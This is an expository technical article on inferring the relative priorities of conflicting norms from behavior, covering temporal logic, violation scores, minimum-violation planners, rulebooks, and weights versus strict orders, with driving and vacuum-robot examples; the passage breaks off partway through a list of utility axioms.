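# Inferring the relative weights and priorities of conflicting norms from observed behavior

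## Norms, conflicts and what a choice between them shows

A norm is a rule about how an agent should behave over time, such as keeping a distance from cyclists, staying on one's own side of the road, or answering when spoken to. People follow many norms at once, and designers of robots and self-driving cars want their machines to follow them too. Sometimes norms conflict, and whatever the agent does will break at least one. Its choice is evidence of which norms it prioritizes. Researchers in robotics and machine ethics have developed methods for turning this evidence into explicit priorities, either numerical weights or a ranking, that a machine can use to plan.

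Take a two-way street with a solid center line. A parked van blocks most of the lane, and a cyclist has stopped beside it. A driver comes up behind. The oncoming lane is empty. She has three options, and each breaks one rule:

- She can squeeze past the cyclist without leaving her lane. That breaks rule A, which tells drivers to keep a safe distance from cyclists.
- She can swing out over the solid line and pass with room to spare. That breaks rule B, which forbids crossing the line.
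- She can wait behind the van while cars pile up behind her. That breaks rule C, which tells drivers not to block traffic.

Suppose she crosses the line. She broke B when she could have broken A or C instead, so B matters less to her here than either of them. Her choice doesn't show whether A or C matters more to her, because a driver who would rather pass close to a cyclist than hold up traffic would cross the line, and so would one who would rather wait behind the cyclist. Of the six strict rankings of three rules, her choice is consistent with two, listed from most to least important: A, C, B and C, A, B.

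A ranking of norms inferred in one setting may not hold in another. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) asked people which norms held in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms that people named applied to only one scene. This result concerns which norms apply, not how they rank, but a ranking can hardly apply in a setting where the norms themselves do not.

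*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy specified its cars' behavior, and one of its examples closely resembles the van street. A car facing an obstacle in its lane can stop, slip past too close, or cross the lane boundary. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the car slips past; if clearance ranks higher, it crosses. Unlike in the van street, stopping behind the obstacle also counts as being too close to it, so an observer can infer less from the choice. A driver who crosses the boundary shows that lane keeping matters less to her than clearance. It must then also matter less than clearance and blockage together, so her refusal to stop adds no information, and crossing yields one comparison instead of the two it yields in the van street.

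### The three rules in temporal logic

To compare rules by machine, someone has to write them in a form that a course of behavior either satisfies or violates. Most of the work in this field uses temporal logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) takes statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the car is over the line", and adds operators for time: $G$ for "always", $F$ for "eventually", $X$ for "at the next step" and $U$ for "until". Signal temporal logic (STL) does the same for measured quantities in real time, and lets each operator carry a time window. Here are the driver's rules in both languages, with a safe distance of 1.5 meters and a window of 20 seconds chosen for illustration:

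| Rule | In words | LTL | STL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always keep clear of the cyclist | $G\,\neg\mathit{close}$ | $G_{[0,20]}\,(d(t) \ge 1.5)$ |
| B | Never cross the solid line | $G\,\neg\mathit{over}$ | $G_{[0,20]}\,(\ell(t) \ge 0)$ |
| C | Get past the van | $F\,\mathit{past}$ | $F_{[0,20]}\,(p(t) \ge 0)$ |

In the STL column, $d$ is the distance to the cyclist, $\ell$ is the distance from the side of the car to the line (negative once the car is over it), and $p$ is how far the car is past the van (negative until it is past). The LTL formula for Rule C has no deadline, so a driver who waits for an hour and then gets through has obeyed it, while the STL formula sets a limit of 20 seconds. LTL can also express a deadline, but only by counting steps.

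What a choice can reveal about a rule depends on how the analyst words the rule. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, split each traffic rule into a premise about the situation and a conclusion about what the driver must do, and they put exceptions into the premise. The solid-line rule is a good candidate for an exception. A survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describes a system whose base rule forbids crossing a solid line and whose second layer permits it, with caution, to get around a stalled vehicle. If the driver's own version of B is $G(\neg\mathit{blocked} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{over})$, where $\mathit{blocked}$ means that a vehicle is obstructing the lane, then she did not break B by crossing. An analyst who wrote B without the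 exception would wrongly record that she gives it low priority.

### How badly a rule is broken

A violation score measures how badly a course of behavior breaks one rule, and is zero if the behavior complies. Censi and colleagues show why a yes-or-no score is often too coarse. If any speeding scores 1, a car that must briefly exceed the limit cannot lower its score by slowing down again. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess.

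STL comes with a score almost for free. Its formulas have a "robustness", a margin by which behavior satisfies the formula (positive) or fails it (negative). For "always" the standard margin is the one at the worst moment, and for "eventually" it is the one at the best moment. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, take the negative part as the violation score:

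$$v_\varphi(\tau) = -\min(0, \eta_\varphi(\tau))$$

where $\tau$ is the course of behavior, $\varphi$ the rule and $\eta_\varphi$ the robustness. Say the driver gets 0.8 meters over the line at the widest point of her swing. Then B scores 0.8 and the other two rules score zero. Had she squeezed past with 0.6 meters to spare, A would have scored 0.9. Had she waited, and been 12 meters short of clearing the van when the window closed, C would have scored 12.

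Standard LTL has no such margin, and Halder and colleagues point out that planners who use it therefore need a measure from outside the logic. One such measure, discussed in the next section, counts the time steps for which the agent has to suspend the norm.

Standard robustness ignores how long a violation lasts. Two drivers who swing equally far over the line get the same score for B, even if one pulls straight back in and the other stays out for the rest of the street. Halder and colleagues ran into this problem with a broken-down vehicle, and built a score that combines the size of the violation with its duration. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for testing self-driving systems, choose how to score each rule separately. For driving on the wrong side, they add up the area of the car that is over the line at every moment. For clearance from a cyclist,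 they take the worst shortfall at any moment, and for progress, they take the closest the car ever came to its target.

Scores let the analyst give each norm a weight, a positive number that multiplies its score before the scores are added up. They also make the lesson of the van street less tidy. With yes-or-no scores, crossing the line shows that the weight of B is no greater than the weight of A or of C. With the scores in meters, it shows only that

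$$0.8\,w_B \le 0.9\,w_A \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8\,w_B \le 12\,w_C$$

Crossing would still be the preferred option even if the weight of C were as little as one fifteenth of the weight of B. The driver compared a particular amount of line-crossing with a particular amount of waiting, so whether the choice shows that C matters more than B depends on the units.

### When norms conflict

Malle and colleagues say a norm conflict occurs when every action in the given context violates at least one norm, as on the van street. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) studies norms that clash in content, meaning that they cover the same behavior in the same context and evaluate it inconsistently, as when one norm requires what another forbids. Rules A, B and C do not clash in this way, since a driver on an empty street can keep all three. The van and the cyclist make them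 incompatible, so finding the conflict requires a model of the street as well as the rules.

The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, the actions available in each state, a starting state, and the probability of moving from one state to another after each action. That probability depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. On the van street, a state would record where the car, the van and the cyclist are, and after each second of waiting there would be some chance that the cyclist rides on. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, label every state with the statements that are true in it, so each LTL formula is either true or false of any run through the process. Markov decision processes normally also have a reward function, which measures how good each step is for the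 agent. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave it out and use the norms to evaluate behavior instead.

The definition of a norm conflict needs more care when outcomes are uncertain. *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) defines one as any situation in which the agent's probability of obeying all its norms at once is zero. Read strictly, this excludes many hard choices. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the cyclist rides on within 20 seconds, the driver might wait, pass inside her lane and break no norm, so her situation no longer meets the definition. She still has to decide whether a nine-in-ten chance of blocking traffic is worse than crossing the line now. Kasenberg's planner would face the same trade-off, because it minimizes the expected violation, and an observer can learn about as much from her decision as before.

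### The inference problem

A planner uses priorities to choose an action. Halder and colleagues rank collision avoidance first, progress second and lane keeping third, and compare five ways of dealing with a broken-down vehicle. None of the leading candidates hits anything. The best one overtakes and pulls back in, scoring 1 for progress and 1 for lane keeping, where lower scores are better. Another stays in its lane and scores 5 for progress and 0 for lane keeping. It would win if lane keeping ranked above progress. An observer who knows the rules and the options can therefore tell from the car's course which of those two rankings it used.

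The inference problem runs in that direction. The analyst has a model of the environment, a list of norms $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$ written as formulas, a violation score $v_i$ for each, and a record of behavior. The priorities are unknown. In the simplest case, with no chance involved and a demonstrator who always picks the least bad option, the task is to find positive weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ such that, for each observed course of behavior $\tau$ and every alternative $\tau'$ that was available,

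$$\sum_i w_i\, v_i(\tau) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\, v_i(\tau')$$

Every option the demonstrator passed up contributes one inequality. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz address the problem of computing the relative importance of a set of LTL norms, expressed as weights, from behavior observed in a stochastic environment. Other researchers look for a strict ranking, or for a rulebook, which may leave some pairs of rules tied or uncompared.

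The data are either demonstrations or pairwise judgments. In a demonstration, someone acts, and the analyst compares what they did with everything else they could have done. A pairwise judgment is a statement that one course of behavior is better than another, usually from someone who has watched both. Judgments can cover situations the driver never encountered. If the analyst shows her the squeeze and the wait and asks which is worse, she has to rank A against C, or at least this squeeze against this wait. The drawback is that her answer is an opinion about driving rather than an observation of how she drives.

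Either way, the inference assumes that the driver saw the cyclist, knew the oncoming lane was empty, and cared about these three rules and no others. The inferred weights are meaningful only if that list of norms is right. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and read this as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. That may be right, but a system that treated the puddle as a possible pothole would have steered the same way for safety, and the maneuver alone doesn't show which reading is correct.

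Finding that list is a separate problem. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, call it norm inference, which means finding a formula that explains a record of behavior. Their method searches for short formulas that the observed behavior satisfies much better than random behavior would. Someone using it might infer $G\,\neg\mathit{over}$ from watching a thousand ordinary drivers, but might conclude from watching only the van street that there was no rule about the line. Kasenberg notes that when norms conflict, the behavior a learner sees may be a compromise between them.

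Both problems are closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior without using explicit norms. Kasenberg and colleagues tested a standard version of it on a simulated care robot that should give care if, and only if, the person's most recent signal was consent. The current state did not record that signal once it had passed. In each of 500 trials, the robot that learned a reward function did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of time steps. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that adding the last signal to the state would fix this, but a designer who knows to add it has more or less worked out the norm already. I think the result is a fair argument for writing out candidate norms as formulas before weighing them, but it is not evidence of how well the weighing works.

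### Why infer priorities at all

The alternative to inferring priorities from behavior is to write them down, which is easy for three rules but hard for many. Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving rules and put the number of possible orders at more than $10^{35}$. (There are only about $10^{17}$ strict rankings of 19 rules, so the figure must include orders that leave some rules uncompared.) One order would also not suit every vehicle, because for an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above staying on the correct side of the road. Halder and colleagues say that working out in advance what to do in every combination of conflicts is often intractable. They also say that weights set by hand depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misread.

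Driving is also unusually well documented. Kasenberg argues that machines will have to learn norms because people may have too many to program in advance, and because norms can differ between cultures and change over time. Traffic law varies by place, and Manas and colleagues mention that turning right on a red light is legal in most US states and illegal in some other countries. How long a driver should wait behind a van before crossing the line probably varies at least as much, and hardly anyone has written it down.

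Censi and colleagues think some priorities can be learned from data, but they would keep the rules that preserve safety at the top regardless of the data, so that a car can learn local driving habits but not dangerous ones. Ideally, they say, the priorities between conflicting rules would come from national regulation based on public debate.

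## How an agent plans when it cannot obey every norm

To infer a driver's priorities from her choice, an observer needs a model of how priorities lead to choices. The usual model is minimum-violation planning, in which an agent that cannot obey every norm chooses the behavior whose violations are smallest in total or least important. The monograph *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a version in which each rule carries a penalty and the planner minimizes the penalties.

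### Skipping steps at a price

Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, planned routes for a self-driving car that must reach a goal but cannot do so without temporarily breaking some rule. To measure how badly a route breaks a rule, they counted the fewest steps they would have to delete for the rest of the route to obey it, then multiplied that count by the rule's priority.

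In an example from Tůmová's doctoral thesis, *Quantitative Formal Methods for High-level Robot Path Planning* (2013), a robot visits regions 1, 4, 3, 5, 3 and 2, in that order. One rule, with priority 1, forbids entering region 3. Deleting the two visits to region 3 satisfies this rule, so the score is 2. Another rule, with priority 3, allows visiting region 4 only after region 5. Deleting the one visit to region 4 satisfies this rule, so the score is 3.

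To find the best route, Tůmová turns each rule into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the facts one step at a time and keeps track of what matters for the rule. She adds a loop to every state that lets the automaton ignore a step, as if it had been deleted. Each use of the loop adds a penalty equal to the rule's priority. She then combines the automata with a map of the streets and searches for the shortest path, comparing paths first by their penalty for the top class of rules, then by their penalty for the next class, and only then by distance.

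In her simulations, a car had to cross a grid with three parallel roads, and the shortest legal route had length 20. When obstacles blocked the correct lane on two of the roads, the car took the third, a route of length 30, to avoid breaking any rule. When every road had an obstacle, it changed lanes to get around one and incurred four penalties for facing the wrong way. It drove on the sidewalk, which broke a rule of a higher class, only when further obstacles blocked the road completely.

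Counting steps works on a grid, but real violations last for different lengths of time. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, multiplied most penalties by duration and added a fixed penalty for each line crossing. In one simulation, two obstacles stood close together in the car's lane. With a rule against driving on the wrong side but none against changing lanes, the car pulled back in between the obstacles. When they added a rule against crossing the dotted center line, with a weight of 10 against 1 for the wrong-side rule, the car stayed out until it had passed both. Staying out scored 84.1 and pulling back in would have scored 87.4, so a somewhat lower weight on lane changes would have reversed the choice. They also ran the planner on an autonomous golf cart in Singapore, which overtook a stalled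 car and returned to its lane.

Other planners of the time did not count steps. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, gave a robot a reward for each formula it satisfied in full and nothing for satisfying one partially. On the van street, a driver who planned this way would lose the reward for rule B as soon as she touched the solid line, and would then have no reason under B to pull back in. Lahijanian (2015), in *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost*, gave partial credit by penalizing a plan according to its distance from satisfying the specification.

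### Keeping or suspending each norm

The step-skipping planners assumed that every action has one known outcome and that the trip ends. Kasenberg and Scheutz extended the idea to Markov decision processes, where outcomes are uncertain and behavior can go on forever. The obvious method there, choosing the policy most likely to obey all the norms, fails when the norms conflict, because every policy then has zero probability of success and careful driving scores no better than reckless driving.

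They first define a norm as an LTL formula paired with a positive weight. A standard algorithm turns the formula into an automaton. For rule B, $G\,\neg\mathit{over}$, the automaton needs only two states, "intact" and "broken". When the car goes over the line, the automaton moves to "broken" and stays there, even if the driver follows the rule from then on.

Kasenberg and Scheutz then let the agent choose, at every step, whether to *keep* or *suspend* each norm. If it keeps the norm, the automaton updates as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Suppose each step lasts a second, and the driver suspends B for the four seconds she spends over the line. She incurs the penalty four times, but the automaton is still in "intact" when she returns to her lane, so B applies to her again.

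That last part distinguishes suspending a norm from giving it up. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) assumes that an agent with conflicting norms must drop some permanently, and gives methods for finding the best set to keep. An agent that dropped B on the van street would be free to use the oncoming lane for the rest of the trip.

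The total price of the suspensions is the violation cost. For norms with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ it is

$$\mathrm{Viol} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, x_{i,t}$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is 1 if the agent suspends norm $i$ at step $t$ and 0 if it keeps it. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and makes later suspensions cheaper. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the driver's four seconds over the line cost $(1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 + 0.9703)\,w_B$, or about $3.94\,w_B$.

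An observer sees the car but not the suspensions. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, get around this by scoring a course of behavior $\tau$ on the cheapest set of steps $N$ whose removal would make it satisfy the formula:

$$v_\varphi(\tau) = \min_{N \,:\, \tau \setminus N \,\models\, \varphi} \; \sum_{t \in N} \gamma^t$$

This is the LTL violation score that counts suspended time steps. Multiplying each norm's score by its weight and adding the results gives the same kind of weighted sum as in the inference problem. Rulebooks instead compare violations by priority. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends them to uncertain outcomes.

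The score suits norms that forbid something better than norms that require something to happen eventually, because removing steps can eliminate a bad moment but cannot add a good one. Rule C has no deadline in its LTL form, so a driver who eventually gets past the van scores zero, however long she waits. If she never gets past it, no set of removals repairs her behavior, and no finite weight on C can express how bad that is. To penalize waiting, the analyst has to reword C as a norm that the driver breaks at every moment she waits, such as "never hold up traffic".

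### From automata to a policy

The planner combines the world and the automata into one larger Markov decision process, called the product. Each product state consists of the world's state and every automaton's state. Each product action consists of an ordinary action and a choice, for each norm, to keep or suspend it. The penalty for an action is the sum of the suspended norms' weights. The automata track whatever part of the past matters to the norms, so the planner needs only the current product state to choose an action.

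The planner then applies value iteration, a standard method for finding the cheapest policy. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest expected violation cost from product state $s$ onward. It satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{a} \Big[ c(a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of the suspensions in action $a$ and $P$ gives the probability of each next state. The planner starts with a guess for every state and recalculates the left side from the right until the values settle. The best action in each state is then the one that achieves the minimum.

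Some norms concern what happens in the long run. A norm might require an agent to keep returning to some place, for example, and the lowest-penalty policy might put that off forever. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore first find the regions of the product in which the agent can remain indefinitely and still satisfy every automaton's long-run condition. They run value iteration inside those regions, and then again over the whole product to find the lowest-penalty way into them. Even inside a region, the lowest-penalty actions might avoid a state that the agent has to revisit. An occasional random action would solve this, but they found it better to discard the higher-penalty actions and search for suitable regions among what remained, which worked in every domain they tried.

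The planner does all this once, before the agent moves. At every step after that, the agent reviews its history and works out which past suspensions now appear to carry the lowest penalty. The driver does not have to decide in advance which seconds to count as violations of B.

The decision can change with the probabilities even when the weights stay fixed. Suppose that each second the cyclist has a one-in-ten chance of riding on, after which the driver can pass without violating any norm, and that C is the reworded norm against holding up traffic. Waiting then has an expected penalty of $w_C / (1 - 0.99 \times 0.9)$, or about $9.17\,w_C$, while crossing the line has a penalty of $3.94\,w_B$. If B and C have equal weights and squeezing past is ruled out, the planner crosses. If the cyclist's chance of leaving is three in ten, the expected penalty for waiting falls to about $3.26\,w_C$, and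 the planner waits. To infer the weights from such choices, as Kasenberg and Scheutz do with inverse norm conflict resolution, an observer also has to know these probabilities.

### The vacuum robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried the planner on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in a two-room home. At each step, a human changes rooms with probability 0.125 and, in three of the four scenarios, makes a new mess with probability 0.2. Vacuuming drains the battery, and the robot has to dock to recharge. They chose the norms and weights themselves and set the discount factor to 0.99. The last column follows from their numbers, because suspending a norm at every step from now on carries a total penalty of $w/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times its weight.

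| Norm | Weight | Cost of suspending it forever |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 | 100 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 | 20,000 |
| Do not injure humans or let them come to harm | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Do not talk to humans while they are speaking | 5 | 500 |

Here the robot cleans because cleaning is itself a norm. Some planners give norms a smaller role. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) uses norms only to constrain an agent's plans and treats an obligation as merely a permission.

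In the **business as usual** scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm. It cannot fully obey this norm because the human keeps making messes and the battery is limited. If it vacuumed until the battery died, it would have to suspend the norm forever, so it cleans as long as it can and then suspends the norm while it recharges.

The robot now has the norm against damage too. A puddle in one room would damage it if it tried to vacuum, but the water will evaporate in three steps. Waiting means suspending the cleaning norm three times, for a total penalty of $1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701$. Vacuuming would incur a penalty of 200. The robot waits, and if the human makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, it cleans that up. On these figures, it would have made the same choice with any weight on damage above 2.9701, so we can infer little from this decision alone about how much weight it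 gives its own safety.

**Broken glass.** The glass will injure the human if they walk in, and damage the robot if it vacuums. It will not go away by itself, and the robot cannot warn anyone. Leaving it for even one step carries an expected penalty of at least $1 + 40{,}000 \times 0.125 = 5{,}001$, because the human has a one-in-eight chance of entering. Vacuuming carries a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums despite the damage.

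The injury norm is not quite absolute. With these weights, the robot would accept a risk of injury just under 0.5% to spare itself one step of damage, since $40{,}000 \times 0.005 = 200$. A designer who finds that unacceptable could make some rules non-negotiable. *Receding Horizon Control Based Online Motion Planning with Partially Infeasible LTL Specifications* (2020) does this by giving violations of hard rules an infinite penalty and violations of soft rules a finite one.

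**The phone call.** There is glass on the floor again, but this time the robot can warn the human, who would then be able to enter safely. The human is on the phone, and stays in the other room while the call lasts. The robot needs one step to get there, and there is a 0.8 probability that the call is still going on when it arrives. If it gives the warning and then leaves the glass where it is forever, the expected cost is

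$$5 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 + \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96$$

Vacuuming the glass would still cost 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up. Almost all of the 103.96 comes from the permanently dirty room rather than from the interruption. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the behavior in all four scenarios reasonable, but they did not compare it with what people would do or would want a robot to do.

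### Limits, and which of them later planners have eased

In the phone call example, changing the discount factor can change the best plan even when the norms and their weights stay the same. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 increases the total penalty for leaving the glass forever from 100 to 200. The warning plan's total penalty is then 203.98, so the robot should vacuum the glass instead.

Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether later wrongs should count for less. They discount later violations because a norm that the agent breaks forever would otherwise have an infinite cost, and the planner could not compare two policies that both break it forever. They considered two alternatives, but planning only up to a fixed horizon would be similarly short-sighted, and minimizing the average cost per step would ignore temporary violations, because a few bad steps average out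 to nothing over an infinite future. *Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (2020) takes the second approach and measures violation per step. That makes sense for a robot on endless patrol, but a driver who crossed a solid line once would have an average violation of zero.

Another limit is that the planner has to know the probability of every outcome. When weights are large, a small error in a probability can change which action it chooses. The sum for the phone call leaves out injury. If the human had even a one-in-400 chance of reaching the glass before the warning, that would add about 100 to the sum, and vacuuming would then have the lower total.

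Later planners have made the most progress on this limit. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Soft Constraints* (2021) uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error, and lets the agent depart from an LTL task that it cannot fully carry out. *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) also works without a model of the world, and handles continuous movement instead of a finite set of states. Its penalty for a violation depends on how far the facts at that step are from the ones the automaton needed, whereas Kasenberg and Scheutz use a fixed weight. Both planners start from one formula with one violation penalty, so anyone who wants to weight norms separately has to build the weights into that penalty.

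An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes along the way. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) bounds how far a learning agent can be from the best behavior after a finite number of attempts, whereas earlier algorithms guaranteed good behavior only in the limit. However, the agent learns to satisfy one specification and does not weigh conflicting ones against each other.

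The remaining limit is that the time and memory Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner needs grow exponentially with the number of norms. Each added norm doubles the number of ways to choose which norms to keep and which to suspend, so the 19 driving rules of Chang and colleagues would give 524,288 combinations for each ordinary action. The number of states also grows. In Tůmová's simulations, combining a street grid of 960 states with only four rules gave a product of 24,000 states.

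Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest identifying the norms likely to matter in a situation and planning with only those. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) takes a similar approach. Its agents always consider prohibitions but ignore each obligation until its triggering condition occurs, then make fulfilling it their goal. This simplifies planning, but the agents cannot anticipate obligations, so they may get into a conflict that Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner would have avoided.

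## Three ways to state priorities: weights, strict orders and partial orders

Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner takes priorities as weights, while Tůmová's compares routes one class of rules at a time. An observer who infers priorities must also choose one of these forms or settle for a partial order. Each form rules out some trade-offs before the observer looks at any data.

Suppose the oncoming lane is busy, so the driver behind the van must either squeeze past the cyclist, which takes a second, or hold up traffic until the cyclist rides on. If each violation is scored by the seconds it lasts, and the norm about cyclists has a weight of 30 and the norm against holding up traffic a weight of 1, she waits if the delay will be under 30 seconds and squeezes past if it will be longer. With weights, enough small violations can outweigh a large one. Under a strict, or lexicographic, order with the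 cyclist norm on top, she waits however long it takes.

People do not always judge by a strict order. Some annotators who compared driving clips preferred a small breach of a higher rule to a large breach of a lower one. But a strict order avoids the problem that weights have with units. It depends only on which of two options breaks each rule more, so switching from meters to feet does not change how the options rank.

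### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues define a rulebook as a finite set of rules with a preorder $\le$, a ranking that is reflexive (every rule ranks at least as high as itself) and transitive (if $r \le r'$ and $r' \le r''$, then $r \le r''$). One rule can therefore rank strictly above another, the two can rank equally, or they can have no ranking relative to each other. Each rule $r$ assigns a violation score $r(x) \ge 0$ to every course of behavior $x$.

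The ranking of rules then determines a ranking of behavior. A course $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a rule } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In words, $x$ may do worse than $y$ on a rule only if it does better on some higher-ranked rule. When the rules are totally ordered, this is the lexicographic order.

One rulebook ranks A (the cyclist) and C (getting past the van) each above B (the solid line) but doesn't rank A and C against each other. With yes-or-no scores, the driver's crossing showed exactly these two rankings. The table applies this rulebook, two sets of weights and two strict orders to the scores in meters: 0.9 on A for squeezing past, 0.8 on B for crossing, and 12 on C for waiting.

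| Priorities | Squeeze past | Cross the line | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A 10, B 1, C 1 | 9 | **0.8** | 12 |
| Weights A 10, B 1, C 0.05 | 9 | 0.8 | **0.6** |
| Strict order A, C, B | third | **first** | second |
| Strict order A, B, C | third | second | **first** |
| Rulebook, A and C above B | worse than crossing | **first** | worse than crossing |

If a truck appears in the oncoming lane and the driver can no longer cross into it, she can squeeze past or wait, but the rulebook does not rank one above the other.

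Giving A and C equal rank would not help, because only a strictly higher rule can excuse a violation. Censi and colleagues prove that two courses count as equally good only if they have the same score on every rule. But they let a designer merge equally ranked rules into one by adding their scores with positive weights. If the merged score is A plus one twentieth of C, squeezing past gets 0.9 and waiting gets 0.6, so the driver waits. A rulebook can therefore use weights within a rank and strict priority between ranks.

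Three edits never reverse a strict preference the rulebook already implies: merging rules, ranking two unranked rules, and adding a new rule below all the others. Adding a rule anywhere else might overturn earlier preferences. This matters for large rulebooks. The production code at nuTonomy had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ordered groups.

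For Censi and colleagues, leaving two rules unranked gives engineers some freedom. In a rulebook inferred from behavior, an unranked pair is ambiguous, because the driver may have no fixed priority between A and C, or the observer may never have seen her choose between them.

Strict priority can also make a collision more severe. In one of their planning tests, two vehicles appeared about 12 meters ahead of a car traveling at 9.5 meters per second, too close for it to avoid a collision. With one rule covering all collisions, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave it more distance to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit, at a higher expected speed than when it swerved, a vehicle driving the wrong way.

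### When weights can reproduce a strict order

Whether weights can reproduce a strict order depends on the values that violation scores can take. Suppose $x$ beats $y$ under a strict order. Let $r$ be the highest-ranked rule on which their scores differ, with $m$ rules below it. Then $x$ scores lower on $r$ but may score higher on all $m$ rules below.

If every score is 0 or 1, doubling the weight at each rank is enough. Give each rule the weight $2^m$, where $m$ counts the rules below it. On rule $r$, $x$ saves $2^m$. On the lower rules it can lose at most

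$$2^0 + 2^1 + \dots + 2^{m-1} = 2^m - 1$$

so its total is still lower. Chang and colleagues use these weights to calculate an "error value", which is the sum of $2^m$ over all the rules a car breaks. In their four-rule example, avoiding collisions has a weight of 8 and keeping clear of vehicles on the right has a weight of 1, so a car that breaks both scores 9.

The error value doesn't depend on how badly the car breaks each rule. It also ranks options that a rulebook leaves unranked. On the van street, A and C each have one rule below them, so squeezing past and waiting both score 2. If someone added a comfort rule below A but not below C, A's weight would rise to 4 and waiting would rank above squeezing past, although nobody had compared A with C.

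The same argument works for whole-number scores with a maximum of $V$, such as counts of seconds. The weights are now powers of $V+1$. On rule $r$, $x$ saves at least $(V+1)^m$, and on the lower rules it loses at most

$$V \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} (V+1)^k = (V+1)^m - 1$$

These weights grow quickly with the number of rules. For 19 rules in a strict order, the top weight is 262,144 times the bottom one with yes-or-no scores, and about $6 \times 10^{23}$ times with scores of up to 20 seconds. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so in the second case, adding the weighted scores would lose those of the lowest rules entirely.

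If violations can be arbitrarily small, no finite weights can reproduce a strict order. Let the higher rule have weight $w_1$ and the lower rule $w_2$. Suppose $x$ breaks only the higher rule, by $\varepsilon$, and $y$ breaks only the lower rule, by 1. The strict order prefers $y$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$, but the weighted sum prefers $x$ when $\varepsilon < w_2 / w_1$.

More complicated formulas do not solve the problem. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1954 result by the economist Gérard Debreu that no real-valued function can represent the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers. If a function $f$ did, then $f(a,0)$ would be less than $f(a,1)$ for each score $a$ on the higher rule, and the intervals between these two values could not overlap for different values of $a$. Each interval would contain a different rational number, but there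 are more real values of $a$ than there are rational numbers.

For any finite set of options, however, steep enough weights can always reproduce a strict order. If $\delta$ is the smallest nonzero difference between two options on any rule and $D$ is the largest, powers of $D/\delta + 1$ suffice, by the same sum as before. So an observer who has seen a finite number of choices, each from a finite list, cannot tell a strict order from steep weights. The two would lead to different choices only over a smaller violation than any seen so far.

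### When a single reward is not enough

Uncertain outcomes make very small expected violations common, because a one-in-a-million chance of a collision counts as a millionth of one. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out which preferences over uncertain sequences of events a single reward cannot express. They start from the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which rests on four axioms about gambles:

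- **Completeness:** any two gambles are comparable.
- **Transitivity:** if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ is at least as good as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$.
- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
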